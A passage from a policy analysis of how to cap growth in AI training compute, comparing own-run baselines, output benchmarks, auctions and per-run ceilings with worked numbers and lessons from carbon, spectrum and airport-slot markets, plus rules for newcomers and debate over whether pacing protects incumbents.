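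A fixed total also means that a developer that inflates its output gains allowance at the others' expense. If A raises its output by 10% and nobody else does, its allowance rises from 120 to about 127 units. If D instead doubles its output, its allowance rises from 15 to about 29. The motive is weaker for a large developer, because its own growth also raises the combined output that the regulator divides by. An extra 1% of output gives A about 0.6% more allowance and D about 0.95% more. If all four raise their output by the same percentage, none of them gains allowance, though their customers may have got cheaper service in the meantime.

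## Auctioning a fixed total of compute allowances

If the regulator divides a fixed total of allowances among developers according to their output, they can still inflate that output to get a larger share. In an auction, the regulator sells the allowances instead, and developers' records don't affect how much they may buy.

### One round with 300 units for sale

The EU sells carbon allowances this way, and the rules in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2830* (2023) would need few changes to work for compute. Bidders submit sealed bids, each stating a quantity and a price. The auction platform sorts the bids from the highest price to the lowest, ordering tied bids at random, and adds up the quantities until they reach the amount on sale. Every winner pays the clearing price, which is the price of the last bid needed to reach that amount.

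Suppose the regulator sells 300 allowances, each permitting one unit of training compute during the year. That total is 1.5 times the combined size of the sample industry's largest runs. A developer may submit several bids, because the first allowances are usually worth more to it than the last.

| Bid | Units wanted | Price offered per unit | Running total | Units won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first bid | 100 | $10 million | 100 | 100 |
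| B, first bid | 60 | $9 million | 160 | 60 |
| C | 40 | $8 million | 200 | 40 |
| E | 20 | $7 million | 220 | 20 |
| A, second bid | 50 | $6 million | 270 | 50 |
| B, second bid | 40 | $5 million | 310 | 30 |
| D | 20 | $4 million | 330 | 0 |

The clearing price is $5 million a unit and the government raises $1.5 billion. Developer A's 100-unit run, assumed earlier to cost $500 million, would need another $500 million in allowances, doubling the cost of training. E gets 20 units although it has never trained a large model, while D, which has a record, bids too little and gets none.

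Under these rules a larger past run does not get a developer more allowances, so developers have no reason to inflate their baselines. That motive can return if the regulator calculates the total from past use. If A enlarged its last run from 100 units to 140, a total of 1.5 times combined use would rise from 300 to 360. A would have to bid for the extra 60 units like everyone else, but would benefit from the lower price. A schedule published in advance avoids this too. Developers would still lobby for a larger total, probably together, as European industry did over the benchmarks.

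### Does it matter who gets the allowances first?

A standard result in economics suggests that selling allowances instead of giving them away changes who pays but not who ends up using them (the usual reference is Montgomery's 1972 paper, *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs*). The result requires a competitive market, in which no firm is large enough to influence the price and trading costs nothing.

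This is because a firm that uses a free allowance gives up the chance to sell it, which is also why the European power companies made windfall profits. Suppose the regulator gives away the same 300 units according to own-run baselines, and the bids above match what the units are worth to each developer. C then has five units that it values at less than $5 million each, and D has 15. Both sell these units to E, which values them at $7 million each.

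| Developer | Units used after auction | Pays at auction | Free units, own-run baseline | Units used after trading | Pays or receives in trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | $750 million | 150 | 150 | – |
| B | 90 | $450 million | 90 | 90 | – |
| C | 40 | $200 million | 45 | 40 | Receives $25 million |
| D | 0 | – | 15 | 0 | Receives $75 million |
| E | 20 | $100 million | 0 | 20 | Pays $100 million |

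Every developer uses the same amount of compute either way, but free allowances leave A $750 million richer. A tradable own-run baseline would therefore still favour the leader, though in money instead of compute.

In *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance*, Hahn and Stavins (2010) reviewed when this result doesn't hold. The main causes are trading costs, market power, firms that don't minimise their costs, and allocations that depend on what a firm does later, such as output-based ones. They found support for the result in some but not all of the schemes they examined, which covered pollutants from lead in petrol to carbon dioxide.

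European power companies now provide better evidence. Most of them lost their free allowances in 2013, but those in eight lower-income countries kept some. Zaklan (2021), in *Coase and Cap-and-Trade*, compared 304 firms that lost their free allowances with 81 that kept some, using data from 2009 to 2017. If emissions don't depend on who first owns the allowances, losing free allowances shouldn't have changed how much a firm emitted.

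In the full sample, the firms that lost their allowances cut emissions by roughly 9–13% relative to the others. But the two groups' emissions were already following somewhat different trends before 2013. After Zaklan matched similar firms, the estimated cut fell to 5–8%, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Larger firms bought more allowances. The smallest quarter of firms seem to have cut emissions by about 14–19%, perhaps because trading was costly or difficult for them, but they produced less than 1% of the sector's emissions.

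This is decent support for the result, but the matched estimates are imprecise enough that a 15% cut would also fit the data. The evidence also comes from about the most favourable setting one could find, with hundreds of experienced traders and a very active market.

A market with only a handful of AI developers would meet some of the conditions. Trading costs wouldn't matter much when one allowance sells for millions of dollars, and allocations in an auction don't depend on later behaviour. It is more doubtful that developers minimise costs, because they are racing one another and nobody knows what a training run is worth until the model exists. The condition that no firm can influence the price clearly fails. Bornstein and Bedi call the market for the most advanced models an oligopoly, and in the sample auction developer A buys half of the allowances.

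### Why each run needs its own ceiling

Even a perfectly competitive market in compute allowances would have a problem that carbon markets don't. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, so a regulator that fixes the total can ignore who emits it. Calero points out that FLOP aren't interchangeable in this way, since one more FLOP of frontier research doesn't carry the same risk as one more at a startup. This is a large part of why he finds cap-and-trade less attractive for AI.

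If A bought all 300 units, the total would still be exactly what the regulator intended, but A could train a single model with three times the compute of the previous largest run. At 50% a year, growth of that size should take 2.7 years.

The regulator can't fix this by selling fewer allowances. To be sure that no run exceeds 150 units, it would have to sell only 150 in total. If three developers then bought 50 each, the largest run in the industry would be half the size of last year's. A limit on total training can't also set the size of the largest run, so the rule needs a separate ceiling on each run. The ceiling can follow a shared schedule, which in this case starts at 150 units. A developer would then need enough allowances to cover a run and would have to keep it within the ceiling.

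With both numbers, the regulator also controls how many developers can reach the frontier:

maximum number of full-size runs = total on sale / ceiling per run

With 300 units for sale and a ceiling of 150 per developer, at most two developers can reach the ceiling, compared with up to five under a shared ceiling alone. A government worried about stolen models could keep the total close to the ceiling, and one worried about concentrated power could sell several times that amount. No other baseline gives the regulator such direct control over how many developers can reach the ceiling.

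The ceiling has to apply to a model's whole training history. Otherwise, A could buy 300 units, finish a 150-unit run, and continue training the same model with the other 150. The ceiling also makes it safer to let developers save allowances, as carbon markets often do. If A bought 150 units a year and saved them all, it would have 450 in the third year, but the ceiling would limit a run that year to 337.5.

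Montgomery also considered pollutants whose harm depends on where firms release them. Trading simple licences to emit these pollutants leads to the cheapest outcome only if the initial allocation meets a very restrictive condition, and sometimes no allocation meets it. So a regulator shouldn't expect trading to correct a poor initial allocation of compute allowances.

### Whether the richest bidder wins

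A may outbid everyone in an auction because it has the most money. That isn't always bad, since A may also make the best use of the compute, but money could distort the outcome in several ways.

A small developer may not be able to pay what the compute is worth to it. Suppose E values 20 units at $7 million each but can raise only $60 million. At the clearing price it can afford just 12, and the other 8 go to B, which values them less. If E had received 20 units free, it would have kept them. So when budgets are tight, the initial allocation does affect who uses the compute.

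Bidders may also have to finance bids that they mostly lose. Argus Media's *Participation in CO₂ Auction Declines* (2026) reports that 108 bidders in a German national carbon auction on 2 September asked for 508 million certificates and got just under 2% of that. There had been 112 bidders a week earlier, and the report attributes the drop to the low success rate combined with high financing costs. The drop was small, but if financing costs deter some buyers of carbon certificates, they could easily deter an AI startup.

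A rich developer could also buy compute to keep it from its rivals. Cramton, Kwerel and colleagues (2011), in *Using Spectrum Auctions to Enhance Competition in Wireless Services*, explain the motive with a simple model of phone companies bidding for radio frequencies. If an incumbent already holds M licences, the most it will pay for one more is

(M + 1) × monopoly profit per licence − M × profit per licence with a competitor

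Suppose M is 2 and each licence earns $10 million a year under a monopoly but $6 million with a competitor. An entrant will pay up to $6 million for the new licence, while the incumbent will pay up to $18 million, because winning also protects the profits on the licences it already has. In the model, the incumbent wins and pays only $6 million, since bidding stops when the entrants drop out. If taking part costs even a small amount, entrants who expect to lose don't bid.

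Excluding rivals would cost A more in a uniform-price auction, because a higher price applies to everything it buys. To shut out E in the sample auction, A could replace its second bid with one for 100 units at $7.5 million each. It would then win 200 units and pay $1.5 billion, twice as much as before. E would get nothing and B would get 60 units instead of 90. A would gain if weakening B and E, plus the extra 50 units, were worth more to it than the additional $750 million. That amount is five or six days' spending for a company that spends $50 billion a year on compute, as OpenAI planned to in 2026. C would also pay more, $300 million instead of $200 million for the same 40 units.

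The same pricing rule can also give a large bidder reason to ask for less than it wants. If A cut its second bid from 50 units to 30, the platform would have to accept D's lower bid to sell every unit, and the price would fall to $4 million. A would get 130 units for $520 million instead of 150 for $750 million. It would save $230 million by giving up 20 units that it values at $120 million. This lowers government revenue but doesn't harm competition, because B and D get the units that A gives up.

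Several bidders could do the same by agreement. According to Cramton and colleagues, something like this happened in Germany's 1999 spectrum auction. The incumbents divided the licences among themselves, bidding stopped at a low price, and no new company entered the market. Sealed bids and random tie-breaking make such agreements harder, and the EU chose both partly for that reason. But AI developers can see each other's models, data centres and chip orders, so they could often tell who had broken an agreement.

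Calero is concerned that, even without manipulation, an auction may give compute to the developer that creates the most risk, because it goes to the highest bidder. A company that expects its next model to speed up its own research has reason to outbid everyone else, and it is also the company that a growth cap most needs to slow.

### Concentrated bidding in Europe's carbon auctions

The EU's carbon auctions have few bidders for such a large scheme. *EU carbon markets 2026* (2026), a report by the EU's financial markets regulator, ESMA, counts 47 bidders in 2025, although the scheme covers more than 10,000 installations. On average, 24 took part in each auction. The 47 bidders bought 589 million allowances for about €43 billion, and ten of them bought almost 90% of the allowances. Yet ESMA found no significant problem with the market's integrity, and bidders sought 1.68 times as many allowances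 as were available.

Concentrated bidding is therefore not enough to spoil an auction, but much of the reason it does little harm in Europe wouldn't apply to AI. Companies with no emissions of their own to cover bought 77% of the allowances there, and many of them were banks or traders acting for others. Europe also has a resale market, where 13.8 billion tonnes' worth of allowances and related contracts changed hands in 2025, about 23 times as much as the auctions sold. A power company that loses an auction can therefore buy what it needs the same afternoon. If Developer E lost an auction for compute allowances, it could buy them only from the rivals that had just outbid it.

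The EU's main protection against low bids also depends on resale. The auction platform cancels an auction if the clearing price is well below the market price, and spreads the unsold allowances over the next four auctions. Without regular trading, there is no market price to compare against. For this reason, the EU suspends the rule for at least the first two months of its new scheme for heating and road fuels. A compute regulator would probably have to set a minimum price itself.

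### What spectrum auctions show

Radio spectrum auctions are a better comparison for market power, since a few large companies bid against the same rivals they compete with for customers. Governments have mainly guarded against that power by limiting how much spectrum any one company may buy or hold and by reserving part of it for smaller or newer companies.

Purchase limits are common. In most of Europe's auctions for third-generation mobile networks, each bidder could win only one block. The United States let each bidder buy only one of two satellite radio licences, to create two competitors. Regulators later allowed the two winners to merge, as Cramton and colleagues note. A purchase limit therefore needs merger rules.

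Canada has the most informative record on reserves. In 2008 it sold 105 megahertz of spectrum for C$4.25 billion and kept 40 megahertz for new entrants. Hyndman and Parmeter (2011), in *Efficiency or Competition?*, estimated from the bids that the government would have raised about 10% more, or roughly C$425 million, without the reserve. The reserve seems to have cost the government a modest amount, whereas in the simplest model that Cramton and colleagues describe it would cost nothing, because entrants would bid the price up to the same level anyway.

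Christian Dippon, an economist writing for the incumbent TELUS, found that revenue from the same auction was 138% above the average prediction. He mainly blamed the reserve, saying that bidders could buy reserved spectrum in the hope of reselling it at a profit. Both findings could be true, because a forecast can be too low for many reasons. TELUS also had an obvious interest in Dippon's conclusion. Hyndman and Parmeter's estimate is the better guide to the reserve's effect because it compares the same bidders with and without the reserve.

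The price gap was much larger in Canada's later auction of 3.5-gigahertz spectrum, which raised C$8.9 billion. Reserved spectrum sold for C$0.918 per megahertz per person covered, compared with C$3.188 for the spectrum incumbents bought, a discount of 71%. The telecoms consultant Mark Goldberg gives these figures in *Is Canada’s approach to spectrum policy driving up the costs of wireless services?* One company, Videotron, bought 40% of the reserved spectrum. A discount that large helps smaller companies, but a buyer could also make a large profit by reselling, so a reserve needs a ban on quick resale.

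Goldberg's *Spectrum set-asides* cites a 2023 study in which Kent Fellows and Jeffrey Church concluded that the 2008 reserve had a "substantial opportunity cost", because other companies could have used the spectrum.

The definition of a small company can also give developers a reason to stay within it. US regulators planned to reserve up to 30 megahertz in an auction of low-frequency spectrum for bidders that held less than 45 megahertz of such spectrum, according to ITIF's *Foreclosing Incentives* (2015), which opposed a larger reserve. A similar rule for compute might reserve units for developers whose largest run was below 40 units. C would then have a reason to stay below 40, or to report that it had, which is the opposite of the incentive to inflate a baseline.

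### Choosing a purchase limit and spending the money

A purchase limit would curb hoarding better than the ceiling on each run. Under the ceiling alone, A could still buy 200 units and use them for two smaller runs. If no developer could buy more than 150 units, A's attempt to shut out E would fail and the auction would end as it first did. The EU's rules let an auction platform limit any bidder's share of a single auction or of a whole year's sales, after asking the Commission's opinion. For AI, the limit would have to apply to the whole year, include resale, and count affiliates together.

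A limit of half the total, though, still lets A and B buy everything between them. A limit of 100 units would guarantee at least three buyers, but nobody could train a 150-unit model. The regulator would need to sell 450 units for three developers to be able to reach the ceiling. More competition at the frontier therefore requires more total compute, however the auction is designed.

A discount for small bidders is gentler but may not be enough. With a 25% discount, E's $60 million would buy 16 units at the clearing price instead of 12. In the phone licence example, the same discount would let the entrant bid $8 million instead of $6 million, still far below the incumbent's $18 million. The entrant would need a discount of more than two-thirds to outbid the incumbent.

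The regulator could also take back unused allowances halfway through the year and sell them again. But a developer determined to exclude its rivals could use up its allowances on pointless training, as it could under an updating baseline.

The EU auctions carbon allowances at least once a week so that bidders have less at stake in each auction, but two or four auctions a year would suit large compute runs better. If a regulator sold 300 units in 50 weekly auctions, a developer that wanted 150 would have to win half the units in every auction. It might end up with 90 and be unable to complete its planned run. The regulator might also accept bids that count only if the developer wins the full amount.

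The $1.5 billion from the sample auction could pay for auditors, safety research or computing for universities. The regulator could also return it to the industry to reduce opposition, but the refund formula would affect how developers behave. Refunds in proportion to past compute would bring back baseline inflation. Refunds in proportion to purchases would cancel out the price, so bidders would offer more. Equal refunds would give each of the five developers $300 million, more than C, D or E paid, and would encourage companies to split to collect twice.

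A government that keeps the auction revenue may come to depend on it. The EU has sold some carbon allowances earlier than planned to raise an expected €20 billion for its energy programme between 2023 and 2026, and will offer correspondingly fewer later. Selling them early does little harm to the climate, because a tonne emitted in 2025 warms the planet about as much as one emitted in 2028. If a finance ministry did the same with compute, developers could train more now and less later, even though the cap is meant to make them wait.

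## New entrants and developers behind the frontier

In an auction, developer E can buy allowances without a record if it has the money. Money doesn't help under an own-run baseline, where E may never train anything and D needs almost six years to reach the size A has already trained. A regulator that wants own-run baselines for other reasons therefore needs a separate rule for newcomers, and probably for small developers too.

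### Four rules for newcomers and small developers

The simplest option is to exempt small runs. If anyone may use up to 30 units for training and the cap applies only above that, E can start with a 30-unit run. D, growing fivefold a year, gets from 10 to 30 in about eight months instead of 2.7 years. After that, the cap applies to both, and each may use up to 45 units the next year. If the cap covers all R&D, an incumbent such as A could exploit the exemption by paying small developers to run its experiments. Ten of them with 30 units each would give A another 300 units of research, unless the rule counts compute that A buys from others.

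The exemption can also depend on a company's finances. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes testing, transparency and security rules only for models above 10²⁵ FLOP whose developers earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI R&D. If A's 100 units equal the roughly 10²⁷ FLOP of GPT-6 Astra, the compute threshold is about one unit, so D's models would exceed it. But D might still be exempt because of its finances. At the earlier price of $5 million a unit, a company with little revenue could spend just under $1 billion on a single run of nearly 200 units, which is more than A is allowed to train. That exemption hardly matters for a transparency rule, but it would seriously weaken a growth cap that used the same thresholds.

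A reserve instead takes the newcomers' compute out of a fixed total. The regulator could hold back 10% of the 300 units that the four existing developers may use for training between them. E could then get up to 30 units, or 10 if two other newcomers applied. A's allowance would fall from 150 to 135 and D's from 15 to 13.5, so even D would give up compute to a new competitor. If unclaimed units went back to the existing developers in proportion to their records, A would get 15 more units every year that E failed to qualify, and would have good reason to lobby for conditions that E couldn't meet. Cancelling the unclaimed units would remove that motive.

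The regulator could instead give every newcomer the same starting allowance, such as the median of the existing developers' largest runs, which is 45 units. E could then train three times as much as D, whose own record limits it to 15. D would benefit from closing and reopening under another name, so the allowance has to be open to every developer whose own limit is lower. A median also gives the leader a way to hold newcomers back. If A bought B, the remaining largest runs would be 100, 30 and 10, and the starting allowance would drop from 45 to 30. A fixed fraction of the largest run would be harder for the leader to lower.

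Finally, the cap could let followers grow faster. Suppose a developer whose largest run is less than half the industry's largest may triple it each year, while everyone else is limited to 50% growth. D could train 30 units in the first year and 90 in the second, which would reduce A's lead over D from 10 times to 2.5 times. E would still get nothing, because its record is zero. The rule would also favor developers just below the halfway mark over those just above it. A developer with a record of 49 units could train 147, while one with 51 could train only 76.5. B, at 60, might therefore underreport its record to get the faster rate. Barring developers from using that rate to exceed half of A's permitted run would limit the problem.

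| Rule | D's permitted run, first year | E's permitted run, first year |
|---|---|---|
| Own-run baseline only | 15 | 0 |
| Exemption up to 30 units | 30 | 30 |
| Reserve of 10% | 13.5 | Up to 30 |
| Starting allowance of 45, open to all | 45 | 45 |
| Tripling for followers | 30 | 0 |

All four also give an incumbent some reason to set up an affiliate that looks like a newcomer or a follower, so they depend on the ownership tests discussed earlier.

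### How existing schemes treat newcomers

The EU's emissions trading system has the best-known reserve for new entrants. For 2013–2020, the EU set aside 5% of all allowances. It used 300 million of them to fund carbon capture and renewable energy projects, which left about 480 million for new plants and substantial expansions of existing ones. The EU gave these out first come, first served, and by 2020 plants had claimed well under half of them. It started the current period with a reserve of roughly 330 million.

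So the reserve was easily large enough, but it wasn't tested much, since few companies wanted to build cement works in the years after a deep recession. AI would probably be a harder case, because one well-funded newcomer could use up a 30-unit reserve with a single run.

CORSIA, the aviation scheme, gives newcomers a temporary exemption. A new airline owes no credits for three years or until its yearly emissions pass 0.1% of the industry's base-year total, whichever comes first. With 2019 as the base year, the limit is about 600,000 tonnes, roughly the yearly emissions of eight busy long-haul jets. An airline doesn't qualify if it is continuing a business that another airline used to run, so an existing airline can't gain the exemption by moving its business to a new company. Without special treatment, a factor based on an airline's own growth would be harsh on newcomers, because an airline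 with no 2019 emissions would have an own growth factor of 1 and all its emissions would count as growth.

A developer can grow a great deal in three years. At fivefold annual growth, a newcomer that used 5 units of training compute in its first year would use 125 in its third, so only the size limit would constrain it.

Australia is stricter with new facilities than with old ones. Since July 2023, a new facility's baseline has been based on international best practice for its product, adapted to Australian conditions, while existing facilities' baselines are still moving away from their own records. If best practice were 0.7 tonnes per unit of output, a new plant would have been allowed about 0.67 in 2023–24, when the dirty existing plant in the earlier example was allowed 1.12. The reasoning is that someone building from scratch can choose the cleanest equipment. The rule has applied to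 very few facilities so far, so there is little evidence of how it affects investment.

A best-practice rule for compute would be severe. In April, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) put the training of DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, the OpenAI model it imitated. A regulator that took DeepSeek as the standard would start E at a tenth of the leader's compute. But a developer trying something new would have no such model to imitate.

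Airport slots are the closest parallel to a baseline set by each developer's own record. A slot is permission to land or take off at a busy airport at a certain time, and an airline that uses a series of slots at least 80% of the time keeps it for the next year. New, returned and forfeited slots go into a pool, half of which EU law reserves for newcomers. These are, roughly, airlines that would hold at most four slots at the airport that day, enough for two return flights. International guidelines now allow six slots, or three return flights. An airline that wants to grow beyond the limit loses its priority just as it becomes a serious competitor.

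The reserve also covers only the slots that incumbent airlines give up. At Heathrow they give up very few, so newcomers mostly buy or lease slots from other airlines. Oman Air reportedly paid $75 million for one daily pair in 2016. A compute reserve has to come out of the total allowance, because E could wait a very long time if the reserve held only allowances that A and B didn't need.

### Whether capital is the real barrier

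The rules for new entrants may matter little, since so few companies can afford to compete. Leading developers will soon have data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each, according to Epoch AI, and a one-gigawatt site finished in 2026 costs about $45 billion including the chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, combined.

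But E can rent compute instead of building a data centre. A 45-unit run would cost $225 million at the earlier price, and if final runs take a tenth of R&D compute, the rest of the research would bring the total to about $2.25 billion. A few startups can raise that much. xAI was founded in 2023 and two years later had trained Grok 4, the largest run on Epoch AI's list. An own-run baseline adopted at the start of 2023 would have made that run illegal.

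Predictions of who will enter haven't been very reliable. Kumar and Manning expected more developers to train at the largest scale and named xAI, Inflection and Mistral as relatively new developers. Inflection's founders and most of its staff had already left for Microsoft in 2024. In their model, the number of developers that can train at the largest scale depends on the largest run's share of the year's training compute. If the largest run uses half, at most two developers can train at that size, and if it uses 5%, at most twenty can. GPT-3 used 46% in 2020, and the largest model of 2022 used 15%.

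A growth cap would also make capital less of a barrier. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites a trend in which the computation a dollar buys has doubled about every two years. If that continues and frontier compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the cost of a frontier training run would rise from $500 million to about $22 billion in three years. If a cap held growth to 50% a year, the cost would rise to only about $600 million. The rule for newcomers would therefore matter more with every year the cap lasted, because more companies could afford to enter and only the law would be stopping them.

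### How far behind the followers are

According to Epoch AI, models with downloadable weights have trailed the leading models by a roughly constant lag, even though the gap in training compute has grown. Many of these models come from Chinese companies, which the AI Futures Project estimates are four to eight months behind American ones. It thinks much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using methods discovered in the US, and that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted.

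Epoch AI considers three ways a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could stay close behind. One is to invent better methods, but the leaders have more compute for experiments and pay more for researchers. Another is to copy the leaders' methods, as academics did when they came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months. But the leaders can copy smaller developers too, and a developer that copies a method still needs months for a new training run.

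Or it could train on the outputs of the leaders' models. This method, called distillation, is the only one of the three that clearly favours the follower, and Epoch AI weakly guesses that it lets a developer get several times more out of the same compute. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training data. Distilled models can still fall short of the original, especially when they are small. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5% on a test of graduate-level science, while a distilled copy with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%.

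If distillation made D's compute go four times as far, its 15 permitted units would be equivalent to 60. A, with 150, would then have an advantage of 2.5 to one instead of ten to one. But D would depend on A choosing to keep selling access to its best models.

Pilz and colleagues use two effects of more efficient training to explain why followers can keep improving without overtaking the leaders. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less to reach, so more developers can reach it. Training a model to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that every developer gets more from a given budget, so a developer with a larger budget stays ahead and usually finds new capabilities first, including dangerous ones.

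They allow for exceptions. Followers eventually catch up where performance has a ceiling, as in reading handwritten digits. But a leader that loses its technical advantage may still keep its customers, and in a field like trading a small advantage can be worth a great deal.

The access effect is a problem for a newcomer rule. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the rate Barnett cites, an exempt 30-unit run will match A's present 100-unit model in about 13 months. An exemption that covers only harmless models today will soon cover harmful ones too. The regulator could lower the threshold every year, but many more small companies would then exceed it.

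A US cap could hold D to 15 units but wouldn't touch a Chinese developer of the same size. The AI Futures Project admits that pacing within one country doesn't control trailing developers elsewhere, which makes it hard to know how much risk reduction is realistic. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is less worried because the US has about nine times as much AI compute as China. That is a decent argument for capping the leaders, but it doesn't justify holding back American followers.

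### Does a slowdown protect incumbents?

On 18 September 2026, four AI chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. According to the complaint, most of the coordination happened in public on 12 September, when Amodei published his first essay on pacing and Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis responded in agreement.

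Four executives agreeing with an essay in public seems like fairly weak evidence of an illegal deal, though the court may disagree. Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one.

The suit is less of a threat to a growth cap set by law. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. They are also complaining as customers about slower progress, rather than as newcomers shut out of the market. But a private agreement that based each developer's baseline on its own past runs would be much harder to defend than a shared promise to slow down, because it would resemble the way cartels often divide a market, with each member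 given a quota based on its past sales.

Karpf makes a broader complaint about Amodei's plan. He thinks Amodei is sincere and that the plan contains potentially good ideas, but calls it "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic", such as having the government require the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. He expects the company to revise the proposals when they get in its way. Karpf also doubts that evaluators working inside AI companies would stay independent. Evaluators paid well by the companies' funders would have a conflict of interest, and those not paid well would soon apply for jobs at the companies. He thinks bank supervisors avoid this problem only because the government requires supervision and can impose large fines. The same worry applies to whoever audits the training records used to set a baseline.

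Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, likewise accepts that calls for pacing may be sincere, but points out that leading developers would benefit from time to deal with the overhangs their own rapid progress has created. Amodei makes this suspicion of self-interest more plausible when he writes in his first essay that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

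The usual reply is that the rules would exempt small companies. Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication, notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked for fewer hurdles for young companies that aren't working at the frontier, and the thresholds in Anthropic's policy paper are consistent with that request. Such an exemption answers the objection that regulation would overload startups with paperwork, but it doesn't help a startup that wants to reach the frontier, which would lose the exemption as it got close.

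Amodei also writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission, and that a careful company influences others more when it is ahead. If that is right, protecting such a leader might make everyone safer. But Amodei concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, gives this concession more weight. He argues that Anthropic's race to the front induces others to race too, and that Anthropic could set a good example from second place. An own-run baseline would protect the company with the largest run whether or not that company is careful.

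A better argument for keeping newcomers out is the earlier one against convergence, that each additional developer at the frontier adds risk and is one more company to watch. The AI Futures Project gives an example in which the government limits each of three frontier companies to an average 1% risk of causing an AI takeover per month. If the risks are independent, the combined risk over 18 months is about 42%. With five companies it would be 60%, and the regulator would have to cut each company's limit to 0.6% a month to get back to 42%. Pilz and colleagues also expect coordination to become harder, and accidents and misuse more likely, as dangerous capabilities spread.

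Those figures depend on the newcomers being as dangerous as the leaders, and E, with 45 units, probably wouldn't be, at least at first. The regulator can also make a starting allowance conditional on the same security requirements and audits that A faces. Incumbents would then have a reason to lobby for conditions that only they can afford, so it would be sensible to set the conditions before anyone applies and to pay for the audits out of public money or auction revenue.

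### Limiting the cap to frontier companies

A cap that applied only to frontier companies would answer part of the criticism, but someone has to decide which companies those are. Larsen and Dean devote an appendix to how pacing could be limited to them.

One option is Anthropic's threshold, which combines a fixed amount of compute with revenue or spending. Another is to cover developers whose largest run is within a factor of ten of the industry's largest, as in Kumar and Manning's relative threshold. D's 10 units are exactly at that threshold. If A and D both grow by 50%, it rises to 15 units and D is still exactly at the threshold. An error of a few per cent in either company's records would determine whether the law applied to D.

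The AI Futures Project instead defines pacing as controlling when developers build AI systems above a specified capability level. A capability test would catch a newcomer that reached that level with little compute, for example by distilling A's models, but no one can apply the test until the training run is over.

Whichever test the regulator chooses, a developer that crosses the threshold may have to change abruptly. If E has no customers and uses all its chips for capabilities research, then on the day Larsen and Dean's 15% cap on that research starts to apply, E has to cut it by 85% or add 5.7 times as many chips as it already has and use them for other work. E would probably stay just below the threshold for as long as it could. The regulator could phase the cap in by allowing, say, 60% in the first year, 35% in the second and 15% from the third. For two years E could then devote a larger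 share of its compute to research than A could. That would make E attractive to buy, so the higher share should lapse if an incumbent takes it over.

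## Testing a draft rule and combining baselines

Exemptions, reserves and phase-ins interact with the baseline, so it is hard to tell from a draft's text who would gain from the rule. A drafter or reviewer can use a spreadsheet to find many of a draft's problems before developers can exploit them.

### A test that others can repeat

1. Write the baseline clause as a formula. State what counts as compute, the cut-off date and which companies count as one developer.
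2. Apply it to developers of very different sizes, including one with no record. The sample industry will do until the regulator has real figures.
3. Work out each developer's limit for the next five years, assuming that everyone trains up to the limit.
4. Change one fact, leave the rest alone and work out the limits again.
5. For each change, note who gains, the largest permitted run and the total permitted compute.

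The table shows the result of the third step for all four rules, with growth of 50% a year. Each cell gives the limit in the first year and in the fifth.

| Developer | Largest run now | Own-run baseline | Shared frontier | Benchmark | Auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 150 → 759 | 150 → 759 | 120 → 608 | 150 → 759 |
| B | 60 | 90 → 456 | 150 → 759 | 120 → 608 | 90 → 456 |
| C | 30 | 45 → 228 | 150 → 759 | 45 → 228 | 40 → 203 |
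| D | 10 | 15 → 76 | 150 → 759 | 15 → 76 | 0 → 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 → 0 | 150 → 759 | 0 → 0 | 20 → 101 |
| Total | 200 | 300 → 1,519 | 750 → 3,797 | 300 → 1,519 | 300 → 1,519 |

The first two columns depend only on the developers' records and the growth rate. The benchmark column also assumes that the regulator sets the total at 300 units in the first year, raises it by 50% a year, and allows no trading or top-ups, and that A, B, C and D keep 40%, 40%, 15% and 5% of customer use throughout. According to the UK government's *UK ETS free allocation review analytical annex*, free allowances in Britain's carbon market can exceed the industry cap in a year when spare ones are available, so a reviewer should check whether a supposedly fixed total can be exceeded.

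The auction column uses the same totals and assumes that each developer wins the same share every year as it did in the sample auction. The auction has no ceiling on single runs, so A could legally buy all 1,519 units in the fifth year if it outbid everyone.

Those two columns are much less certain than the others. If ten percentage points of customer use moved from A to B, the fifth-year benchmark limits would be 759 units for B and only 456 for A, reversing the order of their own-run limits. A reviewer should try several sets of customer-use shares before drawing any conclusion from these columns.

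The gap in progress may also be smaller than the tenfold gap in compute. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models agreements to restrain AI, assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress at a given level of capability. On that assumption, if A's and D's research budgets differ as much as their largest runs do, A would advance about 3.2 times as fast as D under own-run baselines, which is still a big advantage to write into law for five years.

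### Six events under four rules

In these tests, E stays out of the market until its own turn, which changes the auction results slightly. Without E, A wins 150 units, B 100, C 40 and D 10, at $4 million per unit. The shared ceiling is 1.5 times the largest run by anyone so far, and the benchmark and auction totals are fixed in advance. "Frontier" means the largest run that any developer's first-year allowance permits.

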